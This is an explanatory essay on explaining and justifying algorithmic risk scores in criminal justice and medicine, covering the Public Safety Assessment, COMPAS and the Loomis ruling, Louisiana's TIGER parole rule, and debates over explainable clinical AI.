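# Explaining AI decisions in criminal justice and health care, and the effect of biased training data

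## What would it mean to explain an AI decision in a court or a hospital?

Courts, prisons and hospitals use statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. An *explanation* of such an estimate describes what in the input and the model produced it. A *justification* gives the reasons the estimate is a proper basis for a decision about the person. People often use the two words interchangeably, so they can easily give an explanation to someone who asked for a justification.

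"AI" here covers both arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper, as in some of the tools that judges see, and neural networks, as in some of the tools that radiologists use. Neural networks are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand.

### Two risk scores from the criminal courts

A *risk score* is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to have a recorded outcome, such as rearrest or death. To build one, developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know. These cases are the *training data*, and the recorded outcome the model learns to predict is the *label*. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* uses a small example with two inputs (age and number of prior arrests) and one label (rearrest within two years). The developer works out a weight for each input, which is how much it should count towards the prediction, and then applies the same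 weights to new people.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American judges consult when deciding on release before trial, is nearly that simple. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and chose the nine factors that best predicted a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The weights came from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Stanford Law School (2019) reports that the developers rounded the weights to make scoring easier.

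Anyone can therefore redo the calculation. For example, suppose a 22-year-old man is arrested for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and missed one hearing in the past two years. The points below come from the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

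| Factor | His answer | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
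| Missed hearing, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | None | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

If he had been 23, his new-arrest total would have been 5 and his score 4. At his actual age but without the pending charge, his new-arrest score would have been 3. His missed-hearing score would have stayed at 4, because totals of 3 and 4 both give a score of 4. The PSA is an *interpretable model*, which means a person can follow its whole calculation.

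COMPAS is the best-known contrast. Northpointe, now called equivant, built it for prison, probation and parole staff, and some courts came to use it at sentencing. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections has told the state legislature that staff fill in 137 questions from the criminal record, an interview and the person's own answers, and that software then computes a profile. The department was still running COMPAS from intake onwards in fiscal year 2025. Most of the questions concern needs, such as housing or drug treatment. Equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has six inputs.

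Northpointe has published the shape of one formula. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the violence score is a weighted sum of five things:

violence score = −(w × age) − (w × age at first arrest) + (w × history of violence) + (w × education and work problems) + (w × history of noncompliance)

Each w stands for a number that the guide leaves out. The formula also uses more inputs than it appears to, since the last three are scales built from a total of 25 questions. The software ranks the resulting sum against a "norm group" of other offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10. A 4 means that about 30% of the group look less risky and 60% look more risky. Because the decile is relative, a low one within a very violent norm group need not mean a low risk.

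The guide gives an example of how age affects the score. A 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, first arrested at 33, scores in decile 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score in decile 8. Readers can tell from this that youth raises the score a great deal, but not by how much in any other case.

A *black-box model* is one whose calculation is secret or too complex for a person to follow. COMPAS belongs here because of secrecy alone. Northpointe's own guide calls its risk scales linear equations, which makes them the same kind of object as the PSA, and publishing the weights would open them to anyone with a calculator. (Whether COMPAS is fair to Black defendants is a separate and long-running dispute.)

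### A model that reads an X-ray

Publishing a diagnostic model would help much less. To build software that detects pneumonia, a developer might gather many thousands of old chest X-rays and label each one, often from what a radiologist wrote at the time. A neural network computes an answer for every image, and a training program compares the answers with the labels and shifts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The finished model turns a new X-ray into a number between 0 and 1. The hospital or the manufacturer picks a threshold, and an image that scores above it might move to the top of the radiologist's queue or appear with the suspicious area marked.

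Models that use patient records follow the same steps with other inputs, such as blood pressure, laboratory results, past diagnoses and drugs. The output might be the patient's risk of sepsis, which the software recalculates whenever a new result arrives.

A person can inspect the weights of such a network and still not understand its decisions. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) cites the scholar Burrell's point that optimisation over very many dimensions does not match human-scale reasoning. Developers therefore use a *post hoc explanation*, which a second method computes after the decision. A common form is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the output and may appear as a heat map on an X-ray. Because the explanation comes from a second method, a reader has to consider its *faithfulness*, meaning how well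 it matches what the model computed. The PSA does not raise this concern, since its points are the computation.

An explanation can be faithful to a model that learned from flawed data. Many labels are *proxy labels*, which stand in for what we want to measure, as arrests do for crime and the cost of care does for illness. A model may also learn a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the condition itself. For example, if staff use a portable X-ray machine mainly for patients too sick to leave their beds, the marks it leaves on the image will predict pneumonia quite well.

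### Who makes the decision

The judge makes the decision both when the PSA is used and when COMPAS is used at sentencing. The PSA does not recommend release or detention. Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix linking the scores to conditions of release, and the judge also hears about the strength of the evidence, family ties, work and much else. For COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (reproduced by FindLaw), that a score may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Northpointe expected corrections staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it.

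A 2024 Louisiana law bars prisoners from putting their case to the parole board if a scoring system called TIGER rates them as moderate or high risk. In 2025, ProPublica and Verite News found no other state that uses risk scores to rule people out of parole automatically.

In hospitals, a radiologist usually reads the image, with or without the software's mark, and the treating clinician decides with the patient what to do. This safeguard works only to the extent that the clinician judges independently of the software. *Overreliance*, also called automation bias, is following an AI output when it is wrong.

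Human decision-makers also limit what a published formula can achieve. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a response to researchers who favour simple public models, points out that recidivism risk is one part of a judge's decision and that "there is no decision-making equation" for the rest. The PSA's points are public, but the public can't see how much weight a judge gives them in a given case, and the judge may not know either.

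### How often a score is wrong

Take 100 people leaving prison and a tool that flags some of them as high risk. The figures are invented.

| | Re-arrested within two years | Not re-arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the recorded outcome, here 30%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged (20 of 70, or 29%). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who had the outcome (20 of 40, or 50%). Someone who will stay out of trouble has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge deciding a flagged defendant's case needs the positive predictive value.

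The second of these figures depends on the base rate more than most people expect. Suppose the same tool is used in a clinic where only 6 people in 100 have the disease, and it still catches two thirds of the sick and wrongly flags 29% of the healthy. Of every 100 people, it now flags about 31, of whom 4 are ill. The share of flags that are correct has fallen from half to about one in eight, although the model is unchanged.

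A judge also cannot tell from the table which 20 of the 40 flagged people police will arrest again. Northpointe told its users that the COMPAS scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

### A true explanation that justifies nothing

A parole board refuses to release a man and tells him that three prior arrests raised his score. That may be true, in that the score would fall if the arrests were removed from the input. He can still ask whether any of the arrests led to a conviction, whether they reveal much about him at 60, and whether the law lets the board hold them against him. He may also want to know why six years of good conduct in prison had no effect.

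*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, uses a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. An argument needs data and a warrant, which is the rule that justifies the step from the data to the conclusion. The warrant in turn rests on some authority. The three arrests are data, but the board has given no warrant connecting them to its conclusion.

Writers disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which draws on legal scholarship, treats explanation as part of justification, so showing that a decision was right means saying what led to it and then why that was just. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification says why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. The legal usage suits judges, because we expect them to decide for the reasons they give. The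 looser usage works better for machines. A hospital can have good grounds for acting on a model that nobody understands if careful tests on similar patients show that it is usually right. A points sheet may be a bad basis for an official's decision even if it is easy to follow.

In Louisiana, Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, lost his parole hearing because a risk score called TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, which partly explains his score because past violations weigh heavily in it. But one of TIGER's creators told ProPublica that its purpose was to direct counselling and training to the prisoners who most needed them. Evidence that the score works for that purpose does not show that it is suitable for cancelling parole hearings.

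### One output or the whole system

An explanation can also address either one output or the system that produced it. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives the usual terms, "local" for an explanation of a specific decision and "global" for an explanation of the whole algorithm. Documentation of a system goes beyond a global explanation by also covering where the training data came from, what the label was, who tested the model and on whom, and what the developers meant it for.

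The PSA comes with both sorts of account. Its points tables are public, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires every pretrial report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors along with the three scores. With a neural network, one sort of account can be available without the other. A manufacturer may publish excellent test results for a model but have no reliable explanation of why it flagged a particular patient's scan.

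Michigan provides an example of missing documentation. The state scheduled a trial of a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, which affect how freely they move and which programs they can join, to start on December 1, 2026. Officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate. Cartwright reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026) that the announcement did not explain how officials calculated that figure, what information the assessments use, or whether staff can override them. Telling a prisoner which facts raised his security level would not answer these questions.

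### What each person needs to know

A judge needs to know what outcome the score estimates, how often it is wrong, and whom the tool compared the defendant with. In the Loomis case, the defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge should also know which facts the score already includes, or the same fact may count twice. The trial judge in that case listed Loomis's history, his history on supervision and the risk assessment as grounds for refusing probation, but COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, according to the judgment on FindLaw.

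A prisoner would first use an explanation to catch mistakes. Loomis could check 21 answers on his report, including a count of 12 earlier arrests, but could not see how any of them affected his score. A prisoner also wants to know what would lower the score. Officials had told Alexander that nothing he did could change his, and in a reply to reporters that another inmate wrote out for him, he said, "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores". To challenge the decision itself, he would also need to know the rule and the authority behind it. *Record Sufficiency* points out that people cannot contest what was never recorded.

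A clinician treating a patient often has only a minute or so for the software. The useful facts are whether the developers tested the model on patients like this one, what information it lacked (such as yesterday's blood test or the patient's account of the pain), and which mistakes it tends to make. A heat map may help if it accurately shows what the model relied on, but it may help more to know that the model does badly on patients with old lung scars.

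Patients are less likely to ask for a model's weights than to want to know that software played a part, whether a doctor checked the result, how sure anyone is of it, and what happens if they decline the treatment or ask for a second opinion.

A regulator does not decide individual cases, so it needs documentation of the system far more than reasons for single outputs. The documentation needs to cover the training data, the label the system was trained to predict, the error rates for different groups, and the maker's plan for when the patients or prisoners change and the old error rates no longer hold.

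## Why should anyone have to give reasons for what an AI says?

Writers on ethics and law give five main arguments for requiring reasons: people need them to contest an error, consent to treatment, catch a mistake in time and hold someone responsible, and are owed them as a matter of respect. None of these arguments has won general agreement, at least in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers published over six years and found opinion divided, with no trend towards either side. The arguments also justify different requirements, and only some justify requiring an account of how a model reached its output.

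### Contesting an error

1. People must be able to correct mistaken or unfair decisions by institutions they cannot avoid.
2. They cannot spot a mistake unless they know which rule the institution used and why it thinks the rule is a good one.
3. So the institution must tell them both.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a detailed version of this argument on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning their conduct around them, and getting mistakes corrected. The right to an explanation holds only against institutions that have authority over people and that people can't realistically opt out of. The burden must also be tolerable, both for those who give the explanations and for those who have to use them.

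Vredenburgh argues that people need to hear the reasons behind a rule as well as the result. One might reply that they need only evidence of unfairness. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 without getting any. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test, and his father filed a discrimination complaint based on that score alone. But his father was a retired lawyer, and most applicants would not have seen what the test result might mean.

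People affected by a decision don't always need to know how the rule worked in their own case. An Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for people with seasonal work, who had earned little or nothing in the weeks when they claimed. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debts without a detailed explanation of their own notice.

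That worked because the method was one line of arithmetic. A neural network has no such line to publish, so Vredenburgh suggests describing it through a simpler model that behaves similarly. She accepts a rather abstract description when an institution hands out benefits, but when it imposes serious harms, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply. A prison could hardly use a neural network to set security levels under that standard.

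Vredenburgh acknowledges that the argument has limits. An explanation achieves nothing if people can't appeal, and many people need a free expert to help them use it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An explanation also can't help people plan if their score depends on things they can't change. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner whose TIGER score cost him a parole hearing, could have used an explanation to challenge the rule but not to improve his score.

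Other philosophers doubt that there is such a general right. Taylor argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023) that the reasons people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. According to a summary by the research group MINT Research, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Taylor's objection is weaker against Vredenburgh than against a demand for the reasons behind a system's output, because the reasons for adopting a rule come from the institution, and advances in computer science won't help an agency that can't say why it uses a score.

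### Consenting to treatment

1. Doctors may treat a patient only with informed consent.
2. A patient who does not know how software arrived at a recommendation is not informed.
3. So the doctor must be able to explain the output.

The middle step is doubtful. Patients consent to lithium for mood disorders after hearing about its risks and benefits, although nobody is sure how it works. Often the doctor can't explain the illness either. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and some diagnoses are made by ruling out everything else. The papers they reviewed raise no concerns about consent in those cases, and Blackman and Veerapen suspect this is a double standard.

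However, software can hide a choice of values. A model that recommends chemotherapy may reflect a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that the doctor and patient can't question a judgement they can't see. They were replying to *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), which discusses a similar case in which software ranks treatments by the years of life they add, although the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma blame the lack of choice rather than the software's opacity. They propose that the software list several suitable treatments, and that the software or the doctor explain the risks and side effects of each.

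This remedy works well if the developers know what they told the model to maximise and say so. It works less well for a model trained to copy what earlier doctors prescribed, because the model's values come from thousands of past decisions and a patient may have no way to find out what those values are.

### Is it enough that a tool works?

Lithium is one example in a wider case against requiring explanations in medicine, made by the philosopher Alex John London. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out this case in order to answer it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. In passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London argues that little is known in medicine about underlying causes, and that rigorous trials are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results.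 Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong.

If so, a hospital that gives up accuracy to get an explanation makes a bad trade, because a less accurate test misses more illnesses and sends more healthy people for treatment. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something else to make up for the lost accuracy.

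Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate tool doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. A correct diagnosis helps only if a doctor understands it, believes it and acts on it, and doctors may ignore a tool they can't interpret. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge for themselves, and were not much concerned about its accuracy. A somewhat less accurate tool that doctors can interpret could therefore do patients more good. This would need testing for each tool, but so would London's assumption that the more accurate model will lead to better care.

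The trade-off between accuracy and explainability may be smaller than London supposes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate than interpretable models. Blackman and Veerapen reply that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best overall. That is true, but hospitals choose among the models that someone has built, and the best of those may well be interpretable.

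Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. For software that calculates chemotherapy doses, the grounds for trust would be tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that its results are not an accident of how the model was set up, its record in use, and the judgement of experts. Explaining the software with a second program would not be enough, they argue, because the second program is also opaque and the doctor would need a reason to trust it too. This objection does not apply to a points table like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which can be understood without a second program.

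Durán and Jongsma do not say that a doctor may act on an output just because it is reliable. Suppose software correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction doesn't determine which choice is right, so the doctor has to give reasons for the treatment even if nobody can explain the prediction.

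A reliable model can also become unreliable over time or in a new place. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that rightly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may start recommending unnecessary surgery for people from that area. Many algorithms also change as they take in new data, whereas aspirin works the same way from one year to the next. One of the papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model that outperformed eye specialists during its development, but in a Thai hospital poor lighting left many of the images ungradable.

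Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that drugs go through trials. Babic, Gerke and colleagues wrote in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. They want more trials, at least for riskier devices. Until a tool has been through a trial, its users can't claim the kind of evidence that justifies prescribing lithium.

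### Catching a mistake before it does harm

1. Even a well-tested model will make mistakes that its developers did not foresee.
2. A clinician who can see what an output rests on will catch some of them.
3. So each output should come with an explanation.

In a well-known example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They did die less often, because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. Using the score to decide who could do without that care would have put them in danger. London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under the usual treatment, and that the error lies in using it to answer a different question. Stating clearly what the model predicts would guard against this misuse, but somebody still has to notice the problem, which is easier if the model is readable.

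Babic and colleagues doubt that post hoc explanations would help, because these may not reflect how the software actually made its prediction. They say the doctor gets "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the software works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and even an expert could not say why. Users may also interpret a plausible explanation to fit what they already believed. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists instability and limited fidelity among the failings of current methods, so these problems are not confined to early techniques.

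Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that thorough validation protects patients better than current explanation methods do. Cinà, Röber and colleagues report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that the three accept that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour in general. They object to using explanations for a single patient, because a doctor often can't tell whether a particular explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition.

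Cinà and colleagues think the usefulness of an explanation depends on the data. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same pixels. In a patient record, by contrast, "glucose" means the same thing to everyone who reads it. If the explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the doctor finds it alarming, the doctor has a good reason to distrust the output. They also reject the idea that one must choose between validating a model and explaining it, since developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

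This is a fair answer to Ghassemi and colleagues, but only a partial one to Babic and colleagues. A statement that the model relied on glucose is easy to read and may still be false. The case for explaining single outputs therefore depends on how faithful the explanations are and whether they help doctors catch more errors. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

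### Holding someone responsible

1. Someone must answer for a decision that harms a person.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for relying on an output they had no means of examining.
3. So whoever relies on the output needs an explanation of it.

Durán and Jongsma deny the second claim, because doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and still answer for how they use them. Blackman and Veerapen, who also oppose a general requirement, find this a poor comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They compare AI with clinical guidelines instead. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh them with everything else they know about the patient and answer for the result. Doctors should be judged on whether they decided reasonably, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

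Explanations matter in a harder case, when the doctor and the software disagree. Suppose a doctor thinks a mole is harmless and the software marks it as cancer. If a colleague had disagreed, the doctor could ask why and might be persuaded. With a black box, the doctor can only compare track records or order another test, such as a biopsy. Some writers in the review fear that doctors will follow the software just to avoid blame. A faithful explanation would give the doctor reasons to examine and dispute, but one that misrepresents how the software reached its result could lead a good doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

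After something has gone wrong, a post hoc explanation may even make it harder to establish who is responsible. Babic and colleagues note that such an explanation only approximates what the model did, and that a modern system may chain together several black boxes, each needing its own partial explanation. Court experts would probably learn more from the training data, the test results and the record of regulatory approval. The need to assign responsibility is therefore a strong reason to keep good records and a weaker reason to explain each output.

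### Respect for the person judged

1. Officials and doctors should treat the people they decide about as able to understand reasons and to answer them.
2. Handing someone a bare score treats them as able to do neither.
3. So they are owed reasons, even when the decision is correct.

One argument for giving reasons holds even if an explanation never changes an outcome. Vredenburgh begins with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who is arrested and finally executed without learning the charge. K. can't defend himself, but many readers would think he had been wronged even if he were guilty. One of the medical papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review suggests that a patient with an upsetting diagnosis may keep some dignity by understanding how the doctor reached it. Seth Lazar makes a political version of the argument. According to MINT Research's summary, he holds that people must be able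 to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

A common objection is that the reasons people give for their own decisions can be unreliable. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A judge may sincerely cite the seriousness of the offence when the deciding factor was the defendant's manner. If we accept that from a judge, it seems unfair to demand a true account of a machine's inner workings.

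The objection shows that human reasons are often poor explanations, but they can still be useful as justifications. When judges give reasons, they commit themselves to grounds that an appeal court can examine and the next defendant can cite, whatever the judges were really thinking. A judge who conceals the real reason still wrongs the defendant, and appeal courts will not always find out. A heat map doesn't commit anyone to such grounds. Respect therefore requires the official to say why the score was a fair basis for the decision, and a description of the model is at most part of that justification.

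### Why courts and hospitals may differ

London's argument depends on trials, which are much harder to run on detention than on treatment. Researchers can randomly assign similar patients to care with or without a tool and see which group does better, but a court can't choose at random whom to lock up. It can randomise whether judges see a score, though that mainly tests the effect of showing them the score.

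No one observes what detained people would have done if released. Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants and detain 40, and police later re-arrest 12 of the 60. If the judges had released everyone, the re-arrest rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 had been re-arrested, to 52%, if all of them had. Statistical methods can narrow this range, but only by adding assumptions. The score is therefore hardest to check for the people who were detained. Medicine has a similar gap, as the asthma patients show, but doctors who are unsure which treatment is better can often run a trial.

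Average accuracy also means something different to a patient than to a defendant. Patients and doctors usually want the same thing, and a patient can refuse. If the software is right more often than the doctor, the patient has a good reason to follow it, because the patient both bears the risk of an error and benefits from a correct answer. A defendant detained because a tool wrongly rated him dangerous bears all the harm of that error for the sake of other people's safety, and he never agreed to it. Telling him that the tool is right about most people like him doesn't answer his claim to a hearing on his own case.

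Requiring explanations also sacrifices less accuracy in court than in health care. Babic and colleagues accept that complex models may have little advantage when the data consist of a few meaningful facts rather than the millions of pixels in a set of scans. The PSA needs only nine factors. Cinà and colleagues use the COMPAS recidivism problem as an example of a task where a short, readable model can be accurate.

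The duty to give reasons can apply in hospitals as well as courts. Babic and colleagues make an exception to their argument when software decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because patients competing for a machine are owed a fair procedure. Vredenburgh similarly considers the duty strictest where an institution imposes harms or controls things people are entitled to.

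The need for reasons also depends on how much human judgement is left in the decision. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far do not make explanations necessary when a clinician uses a tool alongside other evidence, but that fairness and fundamental rights weigh heavily against black boxes that decide alone. Under Louisiana's TIGER rule, the score decides alone, since the parole board never weighs a barred prisoner's score against the rest of his record.

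## What must be disclosed about a risk score used in sentencing or parole?

American law has no single disclosure rule. Wisconsin judges may consider a score whose formula is secret if they receive written warnings about it. Idaho forbids trade secrecy for the tools its courts use before trial. A parole board may have to give a prisoner little more than a sentence or two explaining why it denied parole. Most lawyers start with *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

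### How the score entered Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still take them into account.

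Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a background report with COMPAS bar charts attached. The charts showed him as high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. In the same report, the Department of Corrections cautioned that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

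Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. A defendant also has a right to an individual sentence, but the score describes groups. Finally, COMPAS took gender into account.

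### Why the trade secret did not defeat the sentence

Loomis's best precedent was *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). A Florida judge had sentenced Gardner to death after reading parts of a report that the defence never saw, and the US Supreme Court held that this violated due process. Wisconsin's court of appeals later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences. Loomis argued that the weights in COMPAS were like the pages withheld from Gardner's defence.

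The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the trial judge had the same copy of the assessment as Loomis and had not seen the weights either. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. On this view, due process entitles a defendant to see what the judge saw, even if the company that made the tool knows much more.

Correcting an answer would have helped Loomis little, because he could not have told the judge whether the correction changed his score. He also could not argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight without knowing how much weight they had.

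He could still question whether COMPAS worked, and the research was mixed. A 2012 study for New York State found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among their inmates. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not. Nobody had yet tested COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. The court said it was in no position to judge the science. It also declined to consider whether COMPAS would pass the test for scientific evidence at trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

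Secrecy affected the gender claim even more directly. Loomis argued that the formula treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court upheld the use of gender without determining who was right, reasoning that men and women reoffend at different rates and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender, and that he had not brought an equal protection claim, which is the usual way to challenge sex discrimination.

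The supreme court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had said at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

### The limits and the written warnings

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether supervision would be safe. A judge who considers a score must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court reasoned that sentences are meant to punish and deter as well as prevent reoffending, and that COMPAS has no bearing on how much punishment a person deserves.

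These rules are hard to apply together because diverting a low-risk offender is a decision about whether to imprison him. If a judge would have diverted a defendant with a score of 2 but sends an otherwise similar defendant with a score of 9 to prison, it is hard to argue that the score played no part in the second defendant's imprisonment.

The court also required every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score to list these limits and to warn the judge that:

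- the maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and computes the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk (ProPublica's analysis, published that May, was one of them);
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
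- the developers built COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about groups matters most for the violence scale. The Department of Corrections tells its staff that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without any violent offence. A judge who took "high risk of violence" to mean that such a person had a violent record would be wrong.

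### Criticisms of the ruling

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, the only party that knew. She would have required trial judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that judges would take the ruling as permission to rely on COMPAS. They may only consider it, but an appeal court will rarely be able to tell whether a judge has gone further.

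*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) went further and argued that the court had failed to protect due process. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* note doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, because the warnings do not convey how strong the criticisms are and judges are poorly placed to evaluate them. This seems right, since a judge who learns that studies "have raised questions" about a score of 8 still does not know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 3.

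The court also gave too much weight to the trial judge's assurance that the risk assessment had made no difference to the sentence. He had listed the assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and he gave the assurance only after Loomis challenged the use of the assessment. He may well have been right, but nobody can check. Any judge could defend a sentence in the same way, and stating reasons commits judges to very little if they can withdraw one later.

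The court had some reason to rule against Loomis. His lawyer conceded that Loomis would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, and his long record gave the judge ample other grounds for it. But the case for keeping the formula secret was weak. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If so, Wisconsin could have switched to a public formula without losing accuracy.

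### How later courts have treated the question

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Judges elsewhere have tended to decide such cases on narrow grounds.

A Kansas trial judge used a different questionnaire-based tool, the LSI-R, to place a defendant named Walls under strict probation, but let him see only a summary of the results. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that this violated due process. The decision is compatible with *Loomis*, because Walls could not even check the answers about himself. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court did not reach the due process question, because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing.

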